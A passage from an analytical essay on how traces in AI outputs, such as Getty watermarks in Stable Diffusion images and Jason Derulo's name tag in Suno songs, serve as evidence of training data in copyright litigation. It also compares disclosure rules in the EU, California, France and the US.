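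Neither side measured how often watermarks actually appeared. The experts thought Getty's prompts probably overestimated the rate and Stability's probably underestimated it. Stability had stored more than 243 million pictures from users, but Getty decided not to request them after Stability objected to the cost. Smith held Getty responsible for that choice. If a watermark appeared on one picture in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 of them would have had a 95% chance of including at least one example.

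### What Stability's messages added

Stability's internal messages contained some information that could not be learned from its pictures. In February 2023, an employee wrote that half of the data for a model then in training had watermarks. The next month, a colleague reported that a test version of SD XL was producing a watermark "every other generation". The two proportions roughly match, though the messages may be about different models.

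Another message suggests how Getty's mark got past the filtering. When a test version of SD XL drew the mark in March 2023, an employee called it a fluke, saying the team had already removed Getty's pictures. The employee blamed "people copying Getty images to Pinterest". This may have been a guess, but many of LAION-5B's pictures did come from Pinterest.

Smith inferred that Stability's filtering had worked well enough to keep the marks from appearing in normal use of SD XL and version 1.6. Yet Stability admitted that it had trained both models on at least one of the 17 works. As with VideoFactory, the marks largely disappeared from the output even though some of the source's material remained in the training data.

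Getty won only on iStock's mark in the 1.x versions and Getty's mark in the 2.x versions. Even the clearest Getty mark from a real user seemed to read "imaiges", so Smith found it similar to the trade mark but not identical. She called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". She declined to estimate how many Getty pictures Stability had used, partly because nobody knew how many the filters had removed.

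### The appeals and the American case

Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025). Smith refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, so Stability would have to ask the Court of Appeal directly (IPKat, *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*). The Court of Appeal would hear Getty's case in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). The question on appeal is whether a model that stores no pictures can be an infringing copy, so the appeal is unlikely to change what the watermarks proved.

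Getty is also suing Stability in the US. As of November 2025, that case was in a Northern California court, according to HSF Kramer's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*. Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry* reports that Getty plans to rely there on findings from the British case, such as that its works were used in training in the US.

Getty may be able to carry over less from the British case than it hopes. Smith made no formal finding on where the training took place, and Stability made some of its admissions, including the 12.3 million figure, only for the British proceedings. In her order on the appeals (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, High Court of Justice, 2025), Smith also had to record that Getty had abandoned the training claim and that the court had not decided it.

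### A singer's name in generated music

In June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued two companies that generate songs from text prompts, Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York. As evidence that the companies had trained on their recordings, the labels cited a spoken name tag and musical similarity in generated songs. An auditor should treat these as separate kinds of evidence.

The tag belongs to the singer Jason Derulo, who announces his name on many of his songs. Like an agency's logo, it is added to a recording to identify whose it is. A model is unlikely to invent a particular singer's name in the right style by chance, so the tag is good evidence of training on his recordings. The evidence would be much weaker if the tester had typed the name into the lyrics. As with a logo, the tag doesn't show which recording the model learned it from or where the company got that recording.

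The labels also argued from similarity. For example, they prompted Suno with the lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode" and a description of its style, and got songs with a similar melody. The lyrics are weak evidence because they were in the prompt. The melody is better evidence that the model had learned the composition, but it could have learned it from any of the many cover versions. A record label owns particular recordings, so a similar melody supports its case less than a familiar voice saying a name.

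Suno's admissions have since made much of this argument unnecessary. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that the company again admitted using a program called YT-DLP to take training audio from YouTube, a source the tag alone could not have revealed. Suno also admitted building its models from millions of recordings, but argues that this was fair use, an exception in American copyright law.

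The labels filed that second suit in September 2026. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) says the suit covers 60,202 more recordings and was filed after the judge told the labels to bring a separate case instead of expanding the first. Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026) reports that the labels argue Suno found a roundabout way to train its newer v6 models on unlicensed music. Outputs from older models may not help the labels much here, because a tag from a 2024 model is evidence about that model and not about v6, just as Getty's watermarks from version 1.4 were not evidence about SD XL.

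At the end of October 2026, the court had still not decided in the first suit whether Suno's training was fair use. Suno wants the labels' second suit to wait for that decision, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

Warner has settled with both companies and Universal has settled with Udio, but Sony is still suing both. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* describes a second suit over thousands of recordings, which Sony filed in New York after the court refused to let it expand the first. The defendant is presumably Udio, which Sony was already suing there.

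### What disclosure rules change

Getty and the labels both learned more from admissions than from outputs, but they had to sue to get those admissions. Disclosure laws require developers to publish some of this information even if no one sues. Other proposals would make it easier to sue without that information. The table shows how a trace could be used under two laws and two bills.

| Rule | Could a trace trigger a duty? | Could it contradict a disclosure? | Could it shift the burden of proof? |
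|---|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | No, but it could prompt the Commission to investigate | Yes, though the summary leaves out many sources | No |
| California's AB 2013 | No | Yes, including what a developer says about processing | No |
| French Senate bill | It would in effect require the developer to answer | The bill requires no disclosure | Yes, if it makes use plausible |
| TRAIN Act (US bill) | Yes, by supporting a request for records | Possibly, once the records arrive | Only if the developer withholds the records |

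The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the official template, they must name large public datasets and the top 10% of website domains by the amount of content collected, though smaller companies can list fewer domains. They don't have to list individual works. Models released before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

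Suppose a new video model generates clips with Shutterstock's logo. If its summary lists WebVid-10M, the logo is consistent with the summary. If the summary mentions neither WebVid nor Shutterstock, the two may still be consistent, because Shutterstock's site could fall outside the top 10%, or the clips could have come from reposts on a site that the summary does list. A trace can contradict a summary outright only if the developer has ruled out every plausible source of the trace, for example by stating that it trained only on licensed, unmarked footage.

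Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An agency that finds its logo can send the evidence to the Commission, but the Commission doesn't have to act on it, and the agency gains no right to see the training data.

California's law on training-data disclosure, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to provide a general summary that includes the sources or owners of their datasets, whether they bought or licensed them, and whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also state whether they cleaned or processed the data, and why. An auditor could compare that statement with preprocessing traces in the model's output. If a developer reported no such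 processing but its model kept writing placeholders where names should be, the auditor would have a reason to ask who had anonymized the text. The developer's statement could still be true if the corpus builder had anonymized it.

A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would give a trace direct legal weight, which the disclosure laws do not. If a clue in an AI system's development, use or output made it plausible that the system had used a protected work, a court would presume that it had unless the developer proved otherwise. Both the Senate and the National Assembly would have to pass the bill for it to become law.

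The presumption is hard to apply because it concerns a particular work, while a watermark like Getty's identifies only the source. If a court accepted the watermark as evidence that every picture in the archive was used, developers would have to disprove millions of claims, many of them false. If it required evidence about each picture, the presumption would rarely help claimants. A likelihood ratio could help a court decide what counts as plausible, but only if both sides agreed on the work and the rival explanation it concerned.

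Under the American TRAIN Act, which senators reintroduced in 2025, a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could obtain a subpoena ordering the developer to hand over records that identify the works used. A logo or name tag would be a sensible basis for that belief. A court would presume copying only if the developer failed to comply. Traces are better suited to supporting such a request than to proving copying, because they are often strong enough to raise suspicion but too weak to establish that the developer used the work.

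Copyright holders also wouldn't have won either of the main cases through a presumption of use. Stability had already admitted using some of Getty's pictures, and Getty lacked evidence that the training happened in the UK. Suno has admitted training on millions of recordings, but the court still has to decide whether that was legal.
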